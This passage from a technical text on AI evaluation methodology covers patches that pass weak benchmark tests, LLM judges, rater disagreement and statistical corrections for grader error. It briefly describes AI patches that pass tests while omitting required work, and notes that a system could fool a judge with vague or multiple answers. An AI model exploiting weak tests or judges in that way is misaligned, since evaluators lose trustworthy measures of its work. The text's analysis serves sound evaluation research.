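When a patch passes the official tests but fails a new one, the official tests may have missed a bug, or the new test may check for something that wasn't clear from the request. Yao and colleagues built TestJack to distinguish these cases. One agent lists the request's requirements, examines a passing patch, and writes tests for requirements that the patch may violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent compares the test with the request and rejects it if it checks for anything beyond what was requested.

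One task for Navidrome, a music server, requires a new database column for the paths of album images. A patch by GPT-5.6 Sol left out the column but passed. The only graded test is too weak to catch the omission because it just checks whether the program finds the image file.

Requirements that the request only implies are harder to classify. TestJack counts a failure to meet one against the patch unless more than half of the models with passing patches usually skip that requirement, in which case it attributes the failure to the request. Failing a stated requirement always counts against the patch, however many models skip it.

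By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have underspecified requests. One task adds a flag that shows whether a text window is "following the end" of its contents. The request doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off and the window is already at the end. All 30 patches set it to true, but the reference sets it to false. In another task, a monitoring tool announces that a website has recovered once two checks have succeeded. All seven patches report a count of 2 at that moment, but the reference has already reset it to 0. One more sentence and an example in each request would make the expected value clear.

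The behaviour of most models is an imperfect guide to what a competent person would infer. Yao and colleagues point out that models may skip a clear requirement because training doesn't reward untested behaviour, and that several models may share a misreading.

TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) from five benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. It rejected 7.6% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE figure casts further doubt on the 0.3% rate of wrongly accepted patches that Datacurve reported.

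The exact number is uncertain, though. A cheaper version of TestJack writes fewer tests and runs each one on every patch for the same task. It rejected 1,822 DeepSWE patches, compared with 1,240 for the original, and only about 900 patches were rejected by both. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified requests.

### When tests accept too much

A test suite that leaves every design choice open can still accept poor work. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of patches for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, without being told who had written them, and decided whether they would merge each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI systems' merge rates by 68% to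 allow for the maintainers' strictness.

Even after that adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The systems' merge rates averaged 24 points below their test scores. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Whether the working patches count as false positives depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A bug report rarely mentions style, but a competent contributor would know to follow the project's conventions.

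The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer models may do better. The models also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, though human contributors usually do.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found one issue where a valid patch had failed. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of almost one in five. The audits of SWE-bench Verified described earlier suggest that valid patches fail its tests more often than METR assumed.

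If so, METR's merge rates are too low, and the gap between pass rates and merge rates is too large. Suppose a system passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 30 of the 60 passing patches. If they would also merge 10 of the 40 patches that failed, the true merge rate is 40%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. The assumption doesn't affect METR's finding about the patches that passed, since maintainers reviewed those directly.

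Yao and colleagues similarly assume that official tests never require more than the request does. TestJack examines only passing patches, so it can lower a system's score but never raise it, whereas relaxing overly strict tests and regrading failed patches can only raise the score. An evaluator who does just one of these will leave the errors in the other direction uncorrected. Checking some of the qualities that maintainers care about also helps. A program can check formatting and many project conventions, but a person or a model has to judge whether the code is easy to understand.

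## Using people and models as judges

No program can reliably decide whether a summary covers the important points of a report or whether a legal memo answers the client's question, so evaluators give such outputs to human or model judges. A judge can accept a good output that nobody thought of in advance, but which other outputs it accepts depends on the information it is given. Some judges compare the output with a reference, while others rely on their own knowledge, use a rubric (a list of criteria), or compare the output with a person's work on the same task.

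### Judges with a reference

The easiest job for a judge is to decide whether an output means the same as a reference answer. A judge can recognize "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" as the same club, while exact match would count them as different. The reference also helps the judge catch plausible errors. If a system answers that Bill Murray voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a judge who hasn't seen the films might believe it, because Murray is in the 2016 cast. A judge whose reference is "Scarlett Johansson" will reject Murray, but will probably also reject Sterling Holloway, the correct answer for the 1967 film.

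In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge answers. They wanted to replace multiple-choice tests because the options reveal too much about the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, a model they trained to choose an option without seeing the question was right 41% of the time. In answer matching, the tested model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether that answer matches the reference.

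They measured how well each method agreed with the correct verdicts using Scott's π, which is similar to Cohen's kappa. It is

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, a rule-based program supplied the correct verdicts:

| Method | Scott's π |
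|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as judge, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

DeepSeek v3 is about 400 times the size of the small Qwen model, but without the reference it was a much worse judge.

People graded the answers by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models given a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as closely as the graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference again did worse. For the two strongest, DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini, more than 80% of the mistakes were false positives.

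The human graders also compared each answer with the reference, since few people know enough to grade such specialised questions unaided. The study would therefore have marked a judge wrong for accepting a valid answer that differed from the reference. To limit this problem, Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The filter removed more than half of the data, mostly because the questions relied on their multiple-choice options to show what kind of answer was expected.

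The study therefore shows that current models can handle differences in wording, but it didn't test them on questions with several readings, because the filter removed those. Chandak and colleagues point out this limit and suggest storing a list of answers for such questions. They also didn't test whether a system can fool the judge with a vague answer or several answers at once, so a judge's instructions should specify how to grade an answer like "Canberra or Sydney".

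Some models changed rank considerably when answer matching replaced multiple choice. Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B fell on MMLU-Pro, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond, and several proprietary chat models rose. These changes reflect both the removal of the options and the change in grading method. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice because models write longer responses when they have options to discuss.

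Whether giving a judge a reference answer helps with ambiguous requests depends on how many outputs follow another reading. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 60 match the reference, 20 are correct under a different reading and 20 are wrong. A judge that strictly follows the reference makes 20 mistakes, all false negatives. A judge without a reference that accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones makes 10. But if 4 outputs are correct under a different reading and 36 are wrong, the strict judge makes 4 mistakes and the judge without a reference makes 18. An evaluator can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the judge one reference answer for each reading and telling it to accept outputs that match any of them.

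Some requests have too many correct answers to list. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a cycle. Any graph with a cycle is correct, so checking whether an answer is the same as a reference graph is the wrong test. Deciding whether two graphs are the same can also be harder than checking one for a cycle.

### Judges without a reference

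A judge without a reference answer usually gives each output a score, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts and had each judge score every response ten times. A judge's scores for the same response varied between runs. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale, so good and bad responses often tied. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that model judges score inconsistently when they repeat a rating.

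Some of the variation in a model judge's scores is useful information. The model assigns a probability to every possible score, and evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean score, weighted by these probabilities, consistently works better. Suppose a judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the means are 4.4 and 3.2.

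A model judge's scores for a response may vary widely because the model is unsure, even if people would agree about the response. The scores may also be close together but wrong. Bavaresco (2025) therefore recommends checking a model judge against human ratings from the specific task before using it.

### Judges with a rubric

A rubric splits one large judgment into smaller ones. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the evaluator adds up the results. Programs can check requirements in the same way, but a judge can also assess criteria that no program can verify, such as whether a summary explains why sales fell.

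Agreement can be very high when the criteria are concrete. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, uses a model to mark each criterion as passed or failed. The model agreed with human experts on 96.2% of verdicts, compared with about 58% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.91). The experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. According to the paper, such high agreement between experts was expected because the rubrics cover objective facts, such as a computed value within a given tolerance, a required field or a particular format.

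These figures show that people apply the rubric in the same way, but the rubric could still be unfair. For the manager's request, someone who had reading A in mind might write the criterion "The list includes Ellis". Judges would all agree on whether a list includes Ellis, and they would all reject the correct lists that rank customers by number of orders. A better criterion is "The ranking is correct by the measure the answer states." Rubrics, like tests, need to be checked against several different correct outputs, all of which must pass.

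### Comparison with an expert's work

For open-ended work, comparing two outputs can be easier than defining a correct one. *GDPval* (2025) did this with 220 tasks from various occupations. For each task, experts in the relevant occupation received the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main result for each model is how often experts preferred its work to a human expert's.

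Pairwise comparison doesn't tie the judge to one format or approach, so an expert can prefer a solution that neither the task's author nor the human competitor considered. But the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If ties were rare, two graders who guessed would agree on about half of the pairs, which would put the experts about 21 points above chance and the automated grader about 16.

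*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses the same expert work to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, warns that preferring one piece of work to another doesn't establish how good either one is. If the expert's work contains errors, a system can win the comparison with work that is only slightly less flawed. The paper also uses a rubric, so the judge can check work against the task's requirements even when the expert fell short of them. An evaluator can also ask whether each piece of work would be acceptable on its own.

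Judges may mark down a correct answer to an ambiguous request because they interpret the request differently. Suppose a human analyst correctly ranks the top five customers by revenue, while an assistant correctly ranks them by number of orders. Suppose also that the judges are analysts, and seven in ten of them read "top" as revenue. If each judge prefers the list that follows their own reading, the assistant wins only 30% of comparisons and looks much worse than the analyst. Letting judges answer "both are acceptable" would show that the low score reflects a different interpretation rather than a mistake.

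Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes how a model judge can lean towards one of two equally good options, and how the order of the options can affect its choice. Evaluators can present each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

An overall comparison can be reliable even when raters agree only moderately on individual outputs. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a blind evaluation on simulated cases. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.57, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, but all four raters scored the AI system higher than the human audiologists on every dimension shown. Averaging over many cases cancels out random differences between raters, but it doesn't remove a preference they all share, such as one for longer answers.

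### Carelessness, readings and values

We can't tell from the 71% agreement in *GDPval* why the experts disagreed. Perhaps one piece of work was clearly better in every pair and each expert picked the wrong one about 18% of the time. Or perhaps all the experts would agree on 42% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71. In the first case, the experts need more time or better instructions. In the second, most pairs have no single right answer.

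Raters may disagree because someone was careless, because they read the item differently, or because they have different standards. Suppose ten people rate whether the comment "Great job, genius" is toxic. Five take it as sincere praise. Four of them answer "not toxic", and the fifth means to do the same but clicks the wrong button. The other five take it as sarcasm. Three of them consider it toxic, and two consider it harmless.

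The recorded votes are four for "toxic" and six for "not toxic", so a majority vote labels the comment not toxic. Correcting the wrong click changes the votes to three and seven. If the evaluator then adds the rest of the conversation and it shows that the comment was sarcastic, the people who took it as praise will have to reconsider. Most of those who already read it as sarcasm called it toxic. Nobody could tell from the original label that it depended on missing context.

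Each cause calls for a different response:

- To find careless ratings, the evaluator can show some items twice, some time apart. A rater who gives different answers was either careless or close to undecided.
- To find different readings, the evaluator can ask raters what they took the item to mean, then clarify it or accept a rating for each reading.
- If raters read the item in the same way and give the same answer twice but still disagree with each other, they probably have different standards. The evaluator then has to decide whose standards matter for this use, or report the groups separately.

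Discussion also helps separate these causes. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people independently rated how demanding each of 900 sampled items was, from 0 to 5 or more. They then discussed every item whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart until they reached a consensus. This makes sense for a scale with detailed definitions, since one rater has often missed something. On questions of value, pressure to agree could hide a real difference, so raters can instead correct their slips, write down why they still disagree and keep their own ratings.

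Researchers use the term *human label variation* for disagreement between raters that isn't simply error. A majority vote removes this variation along with the errors. The main reason to use a vote is to reduce error. If raters independently make mistakes 10% of the time on an item with one right answer, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But suppose 60% of competent raters would accept an output and 40% would reject it for good reasons. A majority of five would reject it 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. Adding raters makes the label more stable, but the label still doesn't record that 40% of raters would reject the output for good reasons.

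The evaluator can instead store the distribution, here 0.6 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "not acceptable". A model judge that accepts this output every time then no longer counts as a perfect match for the raters. Contested items also remain visible, so the evaluator can investigate them or report them separately. However, the distribution still includes the careless ratings and allows each rater only one opinion.

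### Forced choice and response sets

Many raters can see a case for more than one rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of requiring raters to choose only one, which they call *forced choice*. The alternative is to let each rater select every rating they consider reasonable. These selections form the rater's *response set*.

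Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each rate an assistant's list of the top five customers by number of orders. They must answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Is this the list the manager wanted?" Both think the manager could have meant revenue or orders, so both consider either answer reasonable. Ana gives the assistant the benefit of the doubt and selects "yes", while Ben thinks revenue is a little more likely and selects "no". Their recorded agreement is zero, although they have the same view of the request. If they could select both answers, both would have the response set {Yes, No} and agree completely.

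Forced choice can also create false agreement. A third analyst, Cara, thinks "top" can only refer to orders and selects "yes". She appears to agree with Ana, but Ana would also have accepted "no".

Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with the equation

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ is the share of raters who would have each response set if they thought carefully. The matrix E describes how often mistakes turn one response set into another. The matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a certain response set picks each option when only one is allowed. O is the resulting distribution of forced choices that the evaluator sees.

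Suppose 30% of raters consider only "yes" reasonable, 20% only "no", and 50% both. Raters who consider both reasonable select "yes" 20% of the time. If nobody makes a mistake, Eθ equals θ, and

- share who select "yes" = 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4
- share who select "no" = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

A majority vote rejects the output even though 80% of the raters consider "yes" a reasonable answer.

Suppose a fifth of the raters who would accept both answers overlook the reading that supports "yes". E then moves 10% of all raters from {Yes, No} to {No}. The share who select "yes" when forced to choose falls only from 0.40 to 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38, but the share who report "yes" as reasonable falls from 80% to 70%, so carelessness can also distort response sets.

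An evaluator can't infer the response sets from the forced choices. If 40% of raters considered only "yes" reasonable and 60% only "no", the forced choices would also be 0.4 and 0.6. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, the forced-choice distribution O determines the response-set distribution θ only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set contains exactly one option. Collecting more forced choices doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of O more precise.

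In this model, raters with the same response set are equally likely to make a mistake and have the same habits when they must choose. Real raters may differ. For example, a strict person might select "no" whenever in doubt. Forced choices would then also depend on who rated each item.

### How forced choice selects the wrong judge

Evaluators usually validate model judges by measuring how often each agrees with people, then use the one that agrees most. This can fail when people and models tend to choose differently between reasonable answers. The table adds two hypothetical judges to the example. Judge P has the same response sets as the raters but selects "yes" 80% of the time when both answers seem reasonable. Judge Q never considers both answers reasonable.

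| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Selects "yes" under forced choice | Considers "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Judge P | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Judge Q | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Judge Q matches the raters' forced choices exactly, so the evaluator would select it whether they compared majority votes or whole distributions. But if the evaluator wants to know what share of people would find the output acceptable, judge P gives the right answer and judge Q's answer is 40 points too low.

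A measure that uses response sets leads to the better choice of judge. For each option, the evaluator takes the share of raters who consider it reasonable, subtracts the judge's figure, and squares the difference. The mean of these squares is 0 for judge P. For judge Q it is ((0.8 − 0.4)² + (0.7 − 0.6)²)/2 = 0.085. The second term in that sum is for "no", which 70% of the raters consider reasonable and for which the judge's figure is 60%.

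Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks. The tasks included rating the toxicity of online comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and rating the fluency and factual accuracy of summaries. Each model rated every item repeatedly under two sets of instructions, one to select the best option (a forced choice) and the other to select every option that could reasonably apply (a response set). The researchers estimated each model's forced choices and response sets from how often it gave each answer.

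They then measured how well each judge would do in two common uses. One is filtering, where the judge should allow or block the same outputs as people would. The other is estimating how many of a system's outputs have some property, such as toxicity. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by comparing response sets. On one of the inference tasks, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the one that did best on the estimation test.

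On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best match by one comparison of forced-choice distributions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to reconstruct the human response sets. They did this by assuming some probability that a rater who selected the negative option (such as "not toxic") would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis with different probabilities, and how much harm forced choice does depends partly on which one is realistic. But the problem on the fluency task appeared even when they set the probability to zero, because the models' own response sets differed from their forced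 choices. The models' response patterns also varied from task to task, so an evaluator couldn't correct them all by the same amount.

The experiment treats the human response sets as the truth, which suits an evaluator who wants to know whether an output is acceptable under some reasonable reading. An evaluator who wants to predict which single option most people would pick has less reason to avoid forced choice. The models in the fluency example are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the reasoning about judges P and Q applies to any model.

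Evaluators who already have a large set of forced choices can keep using them. They can ask some raters for both a forced choice and a response set, then estimate how often people who select one option would also accept the other. In the example, two-thirds of those who select "no" would also accept "yes", so the share who consider "yes" reasonable is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. In the experiment, between 100 and 200 such paired ratings worked almost as well as complete response sets. This method assumes that the same conversion applies to every item, which held well enough in the experiment but might not when some items are much more ambiguous than others. When there are no paired ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing distributions instead of majority labels, and they showed in their 2024 paper how to give a range for a system's performance instead of a single score.

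### A rating form

According to the 2025 paper, the best solution is to tell raters how to handle an item that has several reasonable ratings. Ana and Ben must each decide what to do about the missing information if they are asked "Is this the list the manager wanted?" The question "Is this list correct under at least one reasonable reading of the request?" has a clear answer, and both would select "yes". In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

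A clearer question can't remove all borderline cases, because words such as "fluent" and "harmful" have no sharp boundary. The form should therefore also allow more than one rating. It could give raters these instructions:

1. Read the request before you look at the output. Write down every reading that a competent person might reasonably have.
2. Read the output. Is it acceptable under at least one reasonable reading? You may add a reading that you hadn't thought of.
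3. Write down which reading or readings it fits. If it fits none, describe the error.
4. Under the reading it fits best, select every rating that you could defend, even if you prefer one of them.
5. If you selected more than one, mark the one you would choose if you had to.

For the list ranked by orders, Ben might write down revenue and number of orders as the two readings, answer "yes" to the second question, and record that the list fits the second reading. He might then select both 4 and 5 for clarity and mark 4 as his preference. The evaluator learns that the list is valid, that Ben is unsure only about how clearly it is presented, and that he picks 4 when he has to choose one score.

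The third answer helps catch mistakes. If one rater rejects an output and another accepts it under a reading that the first didn't write down, the evaluator can show the first rater that reading and ask again. If both considered the same reading but one says the total is wrong, someone can check it. The fifth answer provides the paired ratings needed to reinterpret older forced choices.

Short scales help when raters can select more than one option. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets, {Yes}, {No} and {Yes, No}, while a five-point scale has 31. With eight raters per item, most of the 31 would never occur, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced the five-point scales for summaries to two categories. They also warn that one to three raters per item are too few to show how opinions vary. Selecting several options can take more thought when there are many, but on a yes-or-no question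 it may be quicker than struggling to choose just one.

A model judge can fill in the same form, and asking it for every reasonable rating takes no more calls than asking for one. The evaluator can then compare the model's answers with people's at each step. The model may accept as many outputs as people do but accept different ones, or accept outputs based on readings of the request that no person wrote down.

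## Correcting the score, reporting it and training on it

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can estimate the score a perfect grader would have given. This correction can still leave systems ranked in the wrong order if the grader makes more mistakes on one system's outputs than on another's. When developers use the grader to train a model, the model also changes in response to the grader's mistakes.

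### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two rates describe a grader that either accepts or rejects each output:

- sensitivity, q₁: the share of correct outputs that it accepts
- specificity, q₀: the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects

If the true accuracy is θ, the measured score p includes the correct outputs that the grader accepts and the incorrect ones it wrongly accepts:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀).

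Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' outputs. The formula also applies to matching rules. When every reference is valid and the rule accepts no incorrect answers, q₀ is 1 and the formula reduces to dividing the score by q₁.

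Suppose a model judge accepts 90% of correct outputs (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.7). A system with a true accuracy of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, and one with a true accuracy of 0.9 scores 0.84. The raw score is too high for systems with a true accuracy below 0.75 and too low for those above it. The gap between the two systems shrinks from 40 points to 24, because the judge's errors scale every gap by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here. The correction recovers the second system's true accuracy as (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.9.

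The evaluator has to estimate both rates from a *calibration sample*, a set of outputs that both people and the grader have assessed. If people judge 100 of these outputs correct and the grader accepts 90 of those 100, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9.

For underspecified requests, the result depends on what the people were asked to decide. If they compare outputs with the stored reference, they will reject the same valid outputs as a matching rule, so the estimate of q₁ will be close to 1 and the correction will change almost nothing. They should instead decide whether each output is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the request. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the verdict or settle it by a fixed procedure. Where disagreement persists, they suggest that the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments, such as one based on response sets.

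### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score is uncertain because the evaluator has graded a limited number of outputs and has estimated both error rates from a limited sample. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of graded outputs and the calibration sample has m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect outputs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side. Lee and colleagues also add one accepted and one rejected output to each calibration group, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

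If the judge above gives a score of 0.84 on 1,000 outputs, and the calibration sample has 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, the corrected score is 0.90 ± 0.10. An interval that ignores the judge's mistakes would be 0.84 ± 0.02, which excludes the true value. More than 80% of the corrected score's variance comes from uncertainty about q₁, so having the judge grade more outputs would barely help. Calibrating on 150 correct and 50 incorrect outputs instead would narrow the interval to about ± 0.08. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot sample of about ten outputs of each kind to choose this split.

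It may be better to skip the judge. If people assessed 200 random outputs from this system, the share they accepted would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.04. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' responses. Using the human labels directly would have been more precise for all seven. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model responses, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's judgments would have been more precise. According to their formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction is never more precise, whatever the system's accuracy.

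*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with *prediction-powered inference*. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference subtracts people's average verdict on the calibration sample from the judge's, then subtracts that difference from the raw score. It gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the calibration outputs come from the same population as the test outputs.

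Subtracting the judge's average error can give the wrong accuracy when the calibration outputs come from a different system than the one being evaluated. Suppose they come from an older system with a true accuracy of 0.5, which the judge scores at 0.60. Subtracting that 0.10 error from the new system's score of 0.84 gives 0.74, but the new system's true accuracy is 0.9. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 0.9 if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems.

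### Why one correction cannot serve every system

Reusing the same error rates can go wrong, although it means the evaluator pays for human labels only once. Take systems X and Y from the example of a reversed ranking. X is correct on 90 of 100 items and Y on 80, but on the 30 ambiguous items X always chooses a reading that the reference doesn't cover, so X scores 63 and Y scores 80.

The matching rule accepts no incorrect outputs, so q₀ is 1. Together the systems produced 170 correct outputs, of which it accepted 143, so the pooled sensitivity is 143/170, or 0.84. Dividing both scores by 0.84 gives these results:

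| | Measured score | Corrected with the pooled rate | Own sensitivity | Corrected with own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 63 | 75 | 63/90 = 0.70 | 90 |
| System Y | 80 | 95 | 80/80 = 1 | 80 |

The pooled correction leaves Y in first place and widens its false lead from 17 points to 20. No shared correction could have fixed the order, because as long as q₀ + q₁ is greater than 1, the formula turns higher measured scores into higher corrected ones.

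Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different groups of outputs, such as short and long responses. Separating clear items from ambiguous ones would not help here if the evaluator still pooled the two systems' outputs. On the ambiguous items, the rule accepted 24 of the two systems' 51 correct outputs, a sensitivity of 0.47. Dividing Y's 24 accepted outputs by 0.47 would give an estimate of 51 correct answers to 30 questions.

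The same failure occurs with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The answer key provided the true verdicts. On the biology questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

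| Estimate for biology | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Gemma was better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded the true difference. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to use. A refined version of prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, identified the better model but overstated its lead at about 14 points. The judge was very poor at this task. Its q₀ + q₁ − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, and the correction divides by this number, which magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

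Fiedler also derives the error that results from correcting system A's score with system B's rates. In large samples it is

[θ_A × (q₁,A − q₁,B) − (1 − θ_A) × (q₀,A − q₀,B)] / (q₀,B + q₁,B − 1).

If the evaluator corrects X's score with Y's rates, the error is 0.9 × (0.70 − 1)/1 = −0.27, so X's score stays at 63 instead of rising to 90.

Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each system, with a confidence interval for the difference. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but sharing one isn't necessarily safe when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for Mistral Large included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Reporting the two rates themselves is also important. Graders with rates of (0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) both have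 q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.6, but they would score a system with a true accuracy of 0.5 at 0.60 and 0.40.

Like these two cases, a related finding by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *From Accuracy to Robustness* doesn't involve ambiguous requests. They tested rule-based graders that compare mathematical answers with a reference answer. One widely used grader recognised an average of about 92% of the correct answers from strong reasoning models, a smaller share than from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the strong models solve and that the rules handle badly. A grader's error rates measured on an older model could therefore be wrong for its successor, even when every question is clear.

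### Reviewing rejected outputs

Separate error rates require human labels for each system, and by then there is often a cheaper method. If a grader almost never accepts an incorrect output, the evaluator can leave the accepted outputs alone and review a random sample of the rejected ones. Then

true accuracy = share accepted + share rejected × share of rejected outputs that are valid.

For X, this is 0.63 + 0.37 × 27/37 = 0.90. In a larger benchmark with the same proportions, an evaluator could estimate X's accuracy to within five points by reviewing about 40 rejected outputs. Sampling at random from all outputs would take about 140 labels for the same precision, and estimating X's sensitivity would take more than 500 correct outputs. If the grader also accepts many incorrect outputs, the evaluator has to sample accepted outputs too.

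### Giving a range

When nobody can review the outputs, perhaps because a leaderboard publishes only scores, the evaluator can still report a range from a strict score to a lenient one. The strict score counts only outputs that match the reference, and the lenient score counts any output that might be valid. The true accuracy lies between them if the strict grader never accepts an incorrect output and the lenient grader never rejects a correct one.

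Guerdan and colleagues proposed two such ranges in their 2024 paper. The *prevalence bound* requires only an estimate of how many items have several valid responses, which the evaluator can get by checking a random sample. The *partition bound* also requires knowing which items they are. If the grader makes no mistakes on clear items and accepts nothing incorrect on the others, simple versions of both start at the measured score. The upper limits are

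- prevalence bound: measured score + share of ambiguous items, up to a maximum of 1
- partition bound: measured score + share of items that are ambiguous and on which the grader rejected the output.

| | Measured score | Prevalence bound | Partition bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 63 | 63–93 | 63–93 | 90 |
| System Y | 80 | 80–100 | 80–86 | 80 |

Knowing which items are ambiguous narrows the range of possible scores for Y, which failed only six of them, but not for X, which failed all 30. The two ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't tell which system is better, even though the measured scores seem to show a clear winner. People would need to review only the 36 rejected outputs on ambiguous items to settle the ranking.

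Guerdan and colleagues suggest finding ambiguous items by sorting all items by how much human raters or model responses agree, then choosing a cutoff. Agreement between models is risky evidence because models often interpret an ambiguous item the same way, so ambiguous items could be classed as clear and make the range too narrow. Guerdan and colleagues developed their framework for tasks with a fixed set of options, such as deciding whether a sentence is derogatory. The simple calculations above also work for free text because they use only whether the grader accepted each output, but deciding which free-text items are ambiguous takes more work.

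### What to report

A reader can check a ranking on a partly ambiguous benchmark if the evaluator reports the following:

1. The share of ambiguous items, how reviewers found them and how many items they checked. In the example, it is 30 of 100.
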